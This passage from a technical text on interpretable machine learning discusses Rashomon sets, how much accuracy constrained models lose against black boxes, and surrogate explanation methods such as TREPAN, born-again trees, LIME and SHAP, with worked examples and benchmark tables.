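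Correlation can also make a model look fairer than it is. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Sex was the fourth most important feature. When they chose training settings that also reduced the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more, sex fell to tenth place and the AUC stayed at about 0.93. They conclude that the model relies less on sex, but the census data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, which can give a model much of the same information. To show that men and women get more equal predictions, a developer therefore has to compare the predictions themselves, not just the size of the term for sex.

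In a medical example from Liu and colleagues, FasterRisk produced two point scores from the same records of breast lesions to predict which were malignant. The scores share most of their terms, but one subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the other ignores oval shapes and adds a point for an age of 45 or more. Their AUCs on test data are 0.853 and 0.859, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. Yet for a woman of 50 with an oval lesion and none of the other scored features, the first score gives a risk of 23% and the second 35%.

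The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. Liu and colleagues note that it can be large when features are strongly correlated. FasterRisk searches part of it by swapping one feature at a time for another and keeping the versions whose loss rises by no more than a set margin. Doctors can then choose the score that best fits their knowledge. Comparing these versions also helps a developer who will publish only one. If a feature keeps the same sign and a similar weight in all of them, the data support that part of the explanation. If it disappears from half of them or changes sign, the developer should tell readers that its weight reflects a choice between equally good models.

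## Measuring what a constraint costs in accuracy

Every constraint removes candidate models from the search, so the best constrained model can never have a lower training loss than the best unconstrained one. The constrained model may still do better on new cases, because a flexible model can also fit noise in the training data. A constraint's effect on accuracy depends on the data, so a developer has to measure it.

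Many developers assume that constraining a model makes it much less accurate, and DARPA's graph of performance against explainability illustrates that assumption. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off. Her claim concerns structured data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as age or missed payments. She accepts that deep networks greatly improved performance on images, but she thinks developers can make even those networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

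### Rudin's evidence

The DARPA graph has no units on either axis, and Rudin asks which algorithms could have produced it. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would measure three decades of progress as well as any effect of readability.

Her own counterexample is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. The most accurate models it found were sparse. Better data would presumably have helped a black box too, so the project is stronger evidence for reading models during development than for using a readable one afterwards.

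Rudin also compares COMPAS with the three-rule list that CORELS found for Broward County. On the Florida data, the two are similarly accurate, both for people who were arrested again and for people who were not. The list needs a person's age, sex and number of prior offences, while COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Longer forms also contain more typing errors, and accuracy calculated on clean data doesn't reflect the effect of those errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, against 3% of forms with three.

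The comparison shows that courts gain no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy. People often read more into it, but it doesn't show that three rules match the best black box anyone could train, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. Rudin supports the broader claim with two other studies of re-arrest, in which standard and readable methods were about equally accurate.

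Rudin also cites a 2018 contest held by FICO, an American credit-scoring company, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. She reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes on the contest's data. Her team entered an additive model and won a prize.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin explains these results by the Rashomon set, which she suspects is often large. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class of models $F$ as

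$$R(\theta)=\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training data, $\hat f$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is the margin. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls inside the set.

Suppose a complex class contains 100,000 models, of which 526 are simple and 1% are nearly as good as the best. If the simple models are a random sample of the class, the chance that none of them is that good is about 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the class is that good, the chance rises to 59%.

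One good simple model is enough for a guarantee. Let $L$ be the loss over the whole population, $f_2^*$ the best model in the complex class, and $\hat f_1$ the simple model with the lowest training loss. If some simple model is within $\gamma$ of $f_2^*$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

$$\hat L(\hat f_1)\ \le\ L(f_2^*)+\gamma+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

where $b$ is the largest possible loss and $n$ the number of training cases. For a lender with 10,000 past loans who counts errors, allows a margin of one percentage point and wants 99% certainty, the last term is 1.5 points. The best simple model's training error is then at most 2.5 points above the error of the best complex model. Because the simple class is small, its training error is also a fairly good guide to its error on new loans.

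Semenova and colleagues call the random-sample version of the argument artificial, since real simple models are not chosen at random. They replace it with two conditions. First, every complex model must have a simple model close to it. Second, the loss must be smooth, so that models close to each other have nearly the same loss. When both conditions hold, a large Rashomon set contains an accurate simple model.

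The argument fails if the set is small, because the set is then not guaranteed to contain a simple model. It also fails if the simple class doesn't cover the complex one. For example, if borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, no sum of separate curves comes close to the right answer, no matter how many neural networks do. A developer also can't check the assumption behind the guarantee, because it concerns losses over the whole population. Even after proving that a good simple model exists, a developer would still have to search for it, which can take hours.

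Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect test. The developer first runs several standard algorithms, which takes little computation. If very different algorithms score about the same, without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and the harder search for a constrained model is worth the effort. They also examined 52 public data sets, allowing progressively deeper trees or higher powers in a regression. Each time, the training error of the best model first fell and then levelled off, while the share of good models in the class shrank. The point where the error levelled off was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

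### What noise does to the comparison

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers a reason why Rashomon sets are often large. Noisy labels lead flexible models to overfit, so developers move to simpler classes, where a larger share of models is good. In 19 data sets, that share fell as trees grew deeper and linear models gained terms.

A short calculation shows how noise brings models closer together. If chance reverses each label with probability $\rho$, a model whose error would otherwise be $e$ has a measured error of

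$$\rho+(1-2\rho)\,e$$

With $\rho$ at 20%, models with true errors of 5% and 10% have measured errors of 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so the weaker model now falls within a four-point margin.

The source of the noise matters. If borrowers default because of illnesses and job losses that no feature could predict, the simple model really does lose less accuracy. If the lender's staff recorded repayments wrongly, the simple model is still five points worse at predicting what borrowers do, but the errors in the records make the gap look smaller.

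According to the 2023 paper, a developer who only suspects some noise in the data can expect simpler models to perform well. That seems too optimistic, because almost every real data set contains some noise, including those on which black-box models are clearly more accurate.

### Benchmarks that favour readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They searched extensively for good settings for both groups, using 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This means only that accuracy doesn't always fall as interpretability rises, so there could still be a real loss of accuracy on some of the 20 data sets.

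Their result agrees with earlier work. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), XGBoost (with trees of up to three levels) and two versions of the EBM had the best average results on ten data sets. Four kinds of additive model were within 0.2% of each other in AUC.

The broadest survey, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), covers results from 143 papers and 430 data sets. It found no statistically significant average difference between additive models and neural networks on any of three common measures. The networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more features. Almost all the networks were plain, older designs, so the survey provides little evidence about newer ones. Large differences in opposite directions can also average out to zero.

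In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable methods only with each other, so their study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model over a black box. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 data sets and seven for yes-or-no outcomes on 79. For quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, consistently ranked at the top. For yes-or-no outcomes there was no stable ranking, and neither the size of a data set nor standard measures of its difficulty reliably predicted which method would perform best. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took much longer to train. These results suggest that a lender who tries one readable method and finds it inaccurate has learned little about how accurate the others would be.

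### Where black boxes win

The clearest evidence that black boxes have improved comes from *TabArena*, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data and unrealistic tasks. For each model that needed tuning, they tried the default settings and up to 200 random combinations of other settings. They also consulted the developers of many of the models on how to run them.

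TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A default random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win ten times for every loss. The first version covered 16 models, including the EBM and two kinds of boosted trees that are not constrained to be readable, CatBoost and LightGBM. Boosted trees were still strong contenders, but the best neural networks had caught up with them. Ensembles, which are weighted averages of several tuned versions of the same model, generally gave the best results.

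Tabular foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees by a wide margin. Developers train these large networks in advance on many tables, and the networks then make predictions for a new table without further training. On the leaderboard for all 51 data sets in *TabAbax* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859 points and the tuned LightGBM ensemble has 1,410, which corresponds to TabPFN-3.5 winning on 93% of data sets. The developer's own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), also places the model well ahead of tuned CatBoost and LightGBM. All these models are black boxes, so the figures don't directly measure how much accuracy a constraint loses. But the 2020 study of ten data sets compared additive models only with boosted trees and random forests, and a constrained model that only matches those would now usually be less accurate than the best black box.

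Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A model that was better by a hair on every data set would have an enormous rating. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as

$$\frac{\text{error of this model}-\text{error of the best model}}{\text{error of this model}}\times 100\%$$

averaged over data sets. It is 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5 and 17.1% for the LightGBM ensemble. As a rough guide, if the best model on a data set had an AUC of 0.900 and the error were 1 minus the AUC, those figures would correspond to AUCs of 0.892 and 0.879. A difference of that size could matter to a hospital or a lender.

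These results weaken one of Rudin's supporting claims. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later paper she co-wrote, states that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data, which was easier to defend before foundation models. The results do not refute her main claim, that a trade-off is not inevitable, because they show a lead on most data sets but not all.

TabArena includes only tasks for which a random division into training and test data is appropriate, and excludes data that change over time. It therefore doesn't test something that matters to lenders, whether the foundation models would keep their lead on next year's borrowers.

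Some studies have measured a loss in accuracy directly. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves. The black box therefore correctly ranked 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. A single constraint can reduce accuracy much more when it excludes a pattern that matters. In Koike's figures for bike rentals, an EBM without pair terms had about twice the error of an EBM with them.

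### A comparison on heart attacks

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared a constrained model with black boxes in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 national American health survey of 442,067 respondents to predict who reported ever being diagnosed with a heart attack. Earlier studies of such data commonly reported AUCs near 0.89.

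Two of the 39 features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, were suspicious because people often receive both for a heart problem that doctors have already found. This is leakage, in which a feature contains information that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. The table gives the AUC of four of the ten models before and after removing those two features. For the last column, the researchers trained the models on 34 features that the survey also recorded in 2023 and tested them on 430,755 new respondents.

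| Model | All 39 features | Without the two leaks | 34 features, tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8378 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8395 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8410 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8411 |

Removing the leaks lowered every model's performance by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst of the ten. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of 0.005, and the EBM stayed within that margin against every other model. The EBM was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

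The result may not carry over to other data. In the table, ordinary logistic regression, with one weight per feature, came within 0.0035 of TabICL, so these survey answers evidently contain few complicated patterns for a black box to exploit. The task is also easier than forecasting heart attacks, because it identifies people who have already survived one and know it. The foundation models were also older than those at the top of the TabArena leaderboard.

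### How to measure the cost

To apply the same method to a new problem, a developer should set the margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss in accuracy, before training any model. Otherwise, the developer could choose a margin that justifies either model. The constrained model passes if the confidence interval for its difference from the black box lies entirely above the negative of the margin. In the heart study, the interval had to stay above −0.005.

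Failing to find a statistically significant difference does not prove that two models are equally accurate. With a small test set, the interval for the difference might run from −0.030 to +0.028. It includes zero, so the difference would not be significant, but the constrained model could still be worse by six times the margin. The survey of 143 papers has the same weakness.

The next step is to check for leakage, which occurs when a feature's value would not yet exist at the moment of decision. A lender's records might include calls from the debt-collection department, which happen only after a borrower has stopped paying. The developer can train every model with and without a suspicious feature. If removing it lowers the accuracy of all the models by a similar amount, that suggests the feature leaked the answer. Leakage can also make a constraint seem to reduce accuracy less than it does,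 because any model, constrained or not, can use an obvious clue. In the heart study, the scores of all ten models were within 0.0028 of each other with the leaking features and within 0.0045 without them.

Both models then need the same features, the same division of the data and a comparable search for good settings. Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly, and that journals reward the resulting differences in performance. Tuning can change a model's results more than switching to another algorithm does, and data preparation can affect results more than either. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues added artificial heart-attack cases to balance the data, a common practice in this field, the AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.809.

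Equal effort also means choosing strong candidates for both sides of the comparison. The findings of Billa and colleagues are a reason to try several types of constrained model. The unconstrained candidates should include tuned boosted trees and a current foundation model, since comparing against a weak black box can hide the accuracy lost to the constraint. Choosing among the candidates requires separate validation data. The developer should use the test data only once, after settling on one model for each side, because the best of twenty scores on the same test data is partly luck.

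Test data should come from a later period than the training data, because the model will be used on later cases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues froze their 2022 models, along with the cut-offs for flagging a patient, and applied them unchanged to 2023. Every model lost less than 0.002 in AUC. The EBM's deficit against TabICL grew from 0.0009 to 0.0016, still well within the margin. Some questions were missing from the 2023 core questionnaire, so a model that depended on them could not have been used without changes. A random split would not have revealed this problem. One more year of the same survey is still a mild test, and a lender whose training data come from a boom would want test data from a recession.

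### From a difference in AUC to changed decisions

A difference of 0.0015 in AUC is easier for a hospital manager to interpret as a number of patients. In the 2023 data, at the chosen cut-offs, the EBM and CatBoost both found about 20,100 of the 23,400 people who had had a heart attack. CatBoost wrongly flagged 138,000 people, and the EBM wrongly flagged roughly 2,000 more. A manager can weigh those 2,000 extra unnecessary follow-ups against the value of a model that doctors can check.

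Net figures like these conceal how many individual decisions would change. Suppose a lender tests a black box and a constrained model on 10,000 past loans:

| | Constrained model right | Constrained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 8,300 | 250 |
| Black box wrong | 150 | 1,300 |

The black box is right in 85.5% of cases and the constrained model in 84.5%. The constrained model makes 100 more mistakes, but the two models disagree about 400 borrowers, and the constrained model is right about 150 of them. The lender should review all 400, since some of the disagreements may come from a fault in one of the models, such as an "asthma effect" that the black box has learned.

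The kind of mistake also matters. If a lender refuses applicants above a 20% risk of default, a wrongful refusal counts a quarter as much as a missed default. If the 100 additional mistakes were 20 missed defaults and 80 wrongful refusals, they would be as bad as 40 missed defaults. The lender can estimate how much money it would lose from those and decide whether a readable model is worth that amount.

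A team should also measure the accuracy loss separately for each group, because a small average loss may fall mainly on one of them. In the heart study, the EBM detected 89% of past heart attacks among men but only 75% among women. XGBoost, a black-box model, had almost the same gap, so the constraint had not caused it and switching to XGBoost would not have closed it.

A lender has repayment records only for the people it gave loans to. If the constrained model would approve applicants whom the old system refused, the lender can't tell from those records whether the approvals are mistakes. It would have to grant some of the loans to find out.

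## Fitting a simple model to a complex one

If a constraint reduces accuracy too much, a lender can keep its black-box model and fit a surrogate to describe it. Fitting any kind of surrogate takes five steps.

1. Choose the inputs on which to query the complex model *f*.
2. Run *f* on those inputs and record its outputs.
3. Choose *G*, the class of models that the intended reader can follow.
4. Find the model in *G* that best reproduces the recorded outputs, with a penalty on its size.
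5. State for which inputs the surrogate should hold.

In the first step, the developer has more freedom than someone who trains on labels. A lender can run *f* on refused applicants and even on invented ones, so it never runs short of training cases. But some invented applicants may be impossible. A program that draws each feature separately will produce 19-year-olds with 25 years in their current job. The model *f* returns numbers for these applicants even though it was trained on none like them, and a surrogate with only a few terms may use some of those terms to reproduce these numbers.

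In the second step, scores are usually more useful than decisions. Suppose *f* gives three applicants default risks of 49%, 51% and 99%, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%. If the developer records only the decisions, they won't show that the first two applicants are almost equally risky or that the third is much riskier than the second. *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation* (2019) reports that small trees trained on a black box's probabilities predicted new travel choices better than trees trained on yes-or-no labels. The developer should still compare decisions afterwards, because a surrogate that gives the second applicant 48% is close to *f*'s score but changes the decision from refusal to approval.

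Vidal and Ferry point out that a developer can carry out the third and fourth steps with the exact algorithms for optimal trees and rule lists, replacing the labels with the outputs of *f*. The surrogate then has the highest fidelity possible for its size on the queried inputs.

### A function that no straight line describes

A small example shows how much the result depends on these choices. Let the complex model be

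$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

where the two features are independent and symmetric about zero. The effect of each feature depends entirely on the other. When $x_2$ is 3, raising $x_1$ by one raises the output by 3, and when $x_2$ is −3, it lowers the output by 3.

For numerical outputs, a common measure of fidelity is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

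where $\bar f$ is the average output. It equals 1 if the surrogate *g* matches every output, and 0 if *g* does no better than always predicting the average.

Suppose the developer wants a single weighted sum of the two features to approximate *f* across all inputs. With independent features, the best weight for $x_1$ is its covariance with *f* divided by its variance. That covariance is $E[x_1^2x_2]=E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2]$, which is zero because $x_2$ averages zero. The weight for $x_2$ is zero for the same reason, and the constant is also zero. The best global linear surrogate predicts 0 for every input, and its $R^2$ is 0. A reader who saw only the weights would conclude that neither feature matters, even though *f* is determined entirely by these two features.

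A sum of separate curves does no better. At any fixed value of $x_1$, the outputs average zero over the values of $x_2$, so the best curve for each feature is flat. But if *G* also allows one term that depends on both features, the surrogate can match *f* perfectly.

### Growing a tree by querying a network

TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik applied to the heart patients, produces a tree as a global surrogate. In the thesis that presents TREPAN, Craven (1996) treats extraction as an ordinary learning task, with the network's function as the target. TREPAN therefore needs only the network's outputs, not its internal weights, so a developer can also apply it to other kinds of black box.

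Ordinary tree algorithms have less data to work with after each split. With 303 patients, four rounds of even splits leave about 19 at each branching point, too few to choose the next question reliably. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which extends TREPAN, explains that TREPAN lets the developer set a minimum number of cases for each branching point. If fewer real cases reach that point, TREPAN generates the rest and uses the network to label them.

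TREPAN always expands the branch where another question should raise fidelity most, whereas most tree-growing algorithms finish one branch before they start the next. A developer who stops TREPAN after ten questions therefore gets the ten that looked most useful at the time, rather than a tree that is detailed on one side and crude on the other.

Each question may also take what *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) calls an M-of-N form, such as "Are at least two of these three true: a late payment, debt above 40% of income, an account less than two years old?" A tree that asks about one condition at a time needs five questions for the same rule, because it has to ask about the second and third conditions in two places each. The M-of-N form makes the tree shorter, but each question takes more effort to answer.

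Like other step-by-step methods, TREPAN can miss patterns that appear only when features are combined, and more queries to *f* do not help. In the product example, it would find no useful first split on either feature. Yet if both features were spread evenly over their range, a two-level tree that splits on the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would explain 56% of the variation. An exhaustive search would find such a tree.

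Newer work adds statistical guarantees. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, an algorithm that extracts trees from language models in the BERT family to study gender bias. The developer sets the maximum number of questions, the number of queries and the number of disagreements to tolerate. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that, with a chosen probability, the tree and the model disagree on at most a chosen share of inputs. The guarantee covers only inputs that come from the same source as the queries. If the queries describe impossible applicants, the tree and the model may still disagree often on real ones.

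### Distillation into curves

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student is an additive model, the developer gets a curve for each feature that shows how the teacher's score tends to change with that feature.

*Distill-and-Compare* (2017) adds a second model to this, for auditing risk scores whose formula is secret. The auditor needs a set of records with both the black box's scores and the real outcomes. The auditor trains one additive model, the mimic, to predict the scores and another, the outcome model, to predict the outcomes. Both models belong to the same class and are trained on the same records and features, so the auditor can compare their curves directly.

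Suppose that, on a common scale, three missed payments add 1.2 to the mimic's score and 0.6 to the outcome model's. This suggests that the lender's score penalises missed payments more heavily than the recorded defaults justify. Someone with only the mimic would see the 1.2 but could not tell whether it was too high.

The inference depends on how well both models fit. If the mimic has poor fidelity or the outcome model has poor accuracy, the gap between them may come from a fitting error. *Distill-and-Compare* therefore recommends the richest model class that people can still read. Even when both models fit well, the comparison only finds places where a score departs from the records, so it misses errors that come from misleading records. On the pneumonia records, for example, both models would show asthma lowering the risk, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

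### One tree that matches a whole forest

The surrogates so far only approximate *f*, but an exact match is possible for random forests. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) convert a forest, whose trees vote on each prediction, into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input.

Their method uses the fact that every tree in the forest cuts features at fixed thresholds. Together, all the thresholds divide the inputs into boxes, and within a box the forest's output never changes. The new tree therefore never needs a threshold that the forest doesn't already contain. To find the tree with the fewest levels, the algorithm works recursively on a region *R* made up of such boxes:

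$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the forest gives one output throughout } R\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_{\text{splits of }R}\ \big(1+\max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\,\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\Phi(R)$ is the smallest number of levels a tree needs to reproduce the forest inside *R*. The algorithm stores the answer for each region so that it never solves the same one twice. It must also use bounds to skip most candidate splits, because the number of regions grows very quickly. Nine features with five thresholds each give about 10 million boxes and 800 billion regions. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard.

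A single tree that exactly reproduces a forest's predictions can be far larger than the forest, because it has to work out the vote one question at a time. For example, nine trees that each ask one question, all about different conditions, have 18 leaves in total, while the single tree that computes their majority vote needs 252 leaves.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. The table gives average numbers of leaves.

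| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree, fewest levels | Exact tree, fewest leaves | First tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO credit | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |

On three of the six data sets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest it was compiled from. On breast cancer, every exact tree had at least about 890 leaves, too many for anyone to read as a whole. But the 2,279-leaf tree had only 12 or 13 levels, so a doctor could follow one patient's path through it. The forest is guaranteed to give the same output for any patient with the same answers along that path.

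Many leaves in the exact trees cover boxes that contain no training record, and some of those boxes describe impossible cases, such as pregnant men. Pruning removes every split that has no training record on one side. The pruned trees were far smaller, and their average accuracy on test data was 80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forests. A pruned tree still matches the forest on every training record, since each record ends in the same leaf as before, but it is no longer guaranteed to match on new cases. The breast cancer tree's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so at least 0.7% of its test predictions must have changed.

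These trees are an exception to Rudin's claim that surrogates can't have perfect fidelity. If such a tree is small enough to read, the lender can replace the forest with it, as a constrained model, without changing any decision.

The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still matches the forest everywhere, but its trees were about 20% larger on average. For neural networks, Vidal and colleagues consider an exact match mostly out of reach. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise in which the developer requires an exact match only in regions where real cases are plausible. One such method, by Yajima and Matsui, removes and reweights trees in a forest so that its output stays the same for a chosen fraction of the data.

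### LIME

If no readable model matches *f* everywhere, a developer can try to fit one that matches it near a single case. LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, follows the five steps but uses a neighbourhood around that case instead of the whole population.

In its original form, LIME describes a case by parts that are either present or absent, such as the words of a message or patches of an image. To explain one prediction, it

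1. makes thousands of variants of the case by removing random parts, and runs *f* on each;
2. gives each variant the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original case and $\sigma$ is a width that the developer sets;
3. selects at most *K* parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero; and
4. fits a weighted sum of those *K* parts by least squares.

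With this formula, a variant at distance $\sigma$ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts less than 2%. The width $\sigma$ therefore sets how local the surrogate is. In the 2016 experiments, LIME used 5,000 variants to explain a prediction of a forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

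For numerical features, the developer can sample nearby values instead. In the product example, the best line for a small neighbourhood centred on (2, 3) is

$$g(x)=3x_1+2x_2-6$$

and the best line near (−2, 3) is $3x_1-2x_2+6$. At (2, 3) the first line gives 6, as *f* does. Elsewhere it is wrong by exactly $(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$, which is 0.01 if both features are 0.1 higher and 9 if both are 3 higher. The two lines disagree about whether $x_2$ raises the output, and both are right about their own neighbourhood.

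Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways even a local fit can fail. First, the parts of the input that LIME uses in its explanation may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model classifies photographs as "retro" by their sepia tone, no patch that LIME could remove would account for the classification. Second, the model may be so nonlinear near the case being explained that no linear model approximates it well. LIME can measure this second problem by checking the linear model's fit on the variants of the case it generates, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the result with the explanation.

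### SHAP

The developer has to choose LIME's distance weights by judgement, and the terms of the fitted model need not add up to the prediction. In the on-or-off version of the product example, if "off" sets a feature to zero, the four variants of (2, 3) have outputs 6, 0, 0 and 0. With equal weights, the best linear fit is −1.5 plus 3 for each feature that is on. When both features are on, this fit gives 4.5, but *f* gives 6.

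Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out to remove this arbitrariness. Their method, SHAP, divides the difference between one prediction and a baseline among the features:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_M$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the baseline output and $\phi_i$ is the amount credited to feature *i*. They require three properties. The amounts must add up to the prediction exactly. A feature that is missing from the case must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its amount must not fall. Only one division satisfies all three, the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the gains of cooperation:

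$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over all sets *S* of the other features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in *S* are known. Equivalently, if we switch the features one by one from their baseline values to their actual values, the formula gives the average change in output from switching the feature in question, taken over all possible orders.

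In the product example, with zero as the baseline for both features, changing $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0, and then changing $x_2$ raises it to 6. In the other order, the whole increase comes from $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3. At (−2, 3), the same calculation gives each feature −3.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that SHAP's result is unique only once someone has fixed *v*, although the uniqueness proof is often taken to mean that SHAP gives the one correct explanation. A different choice of *v* can change the explanation. For example, with a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the explanation of the same output at (2, 3) starts from 1 and credits 2 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$.

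Correlated features make the choice of *v* harder. Suppose again that a lender's applicants all have equal scaled debt and repayments, and that its model uses only debt. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. Knowing either feature then gives the same expected output, so each gets half the credit, even though the model doesn't use repayments. In practice, they simplify the calculation by treating features as independent, which gives debt all the credit. The first version describes what the features reveal about the output, while the second is closer to how the model computes it but involves running the model on applicants whose debt and repayments don't match.

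The calculation is also slow, because twenty features have more than a million combinations and the number doubles with each further feature. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, runs *f* on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but it weights the combinations so that the fit leads to the Shapley values. With four features, combinations of one or three features each have weight 0.25 and combinations of two have 0.125, whereas LIME's weights shrink steadily as more features are off. Kernel SHAP's fit must also match the baseline and the full case exactly. Vidal and Ferry mention a faster algorithm for trees and forests, TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for one particular choice of *v*.

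### What each method answers

For the product example, the three linear accounts look like this:

| | At (2, 3), where *f* = 6 | At (−2, 3), where *f* = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best line for all inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Best line nearby | $3x_1+2x_2-6$ | $3x_1-2x_2+6$ |
| SHAP, baseline zero | 3 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ | −3 for $x_1$, −3 for $x_2$ |

At (−2, 3), the local line gives $x_1$ a weight of +3 while SHAP gives it −3. Both are correct because they measure different things. The local weight measures the effect of a small change from the current values. For example, raising $x_1$ from −2 to −1.5 raises the output from −6 to −4.5. The SHAP value compares the case with the baseline, and it is negative because an $x_1$ of −2 instead of 0 helped lower the output.

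An applicant who wants to know what would improve her score needs the first kind of answer, and the second could badly mislead her. If she asks why her score is worse than a typical applicant's, SHAP is more suitable, provided the baseline is a typical applicant. Even then, she should not read the amounts as separate effects. In the product example, SHAP assigns 3 to $x_1$, but switching on $x_1$ alone does not change the model's output.

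The global line doesn't show an auditor which features matter across all applicants. Averaging local explanations can work better. If both features are spread evenly between −5 and 5, the average absolute SHAP value is about 3.1 for each, which correctly shows that both matter. Ribeiro and colleagues instead choose a small set of representative cases, and the auditor reads the local explanations for those cases together.

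### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Global and local surrogates differ in degree. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes every surrogate by its complexity, fidelity and coverage (the size of the region it approximates). Improving one usually makes at least one of the others worse.

In the product example, suppose again that both features are spread evenly between −5 and 5. The developer fits a line to all inputs within a square around (2, 3), leaving out any part of the square outside that range.

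| Largest distance from (2, 3) in either feature | Share of all inputs covered | Best line | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $3x_1+2x_2-6$ | 0.98 |
| 2 | 16% | $3x_1+2x_2-6$ | 0.91 |
| 4 | 42% | $2x_1+1.5x_2-3$ | 0.65 |
| 6 | 72% | $x_1+0.5x_2-0.5$ | 0.18 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

All five surrogates have the same form, so their complexity is nearly constant and the developer gains coverage by giving up fidelity. Allowing a little more complexity changes this trade-off. The surrogate "$2.5x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive, otherwise $-2.5x_2$" covers all inputs and has an $R^2$ of 0.75, but it adds one check, whether $x_1$ is positive.

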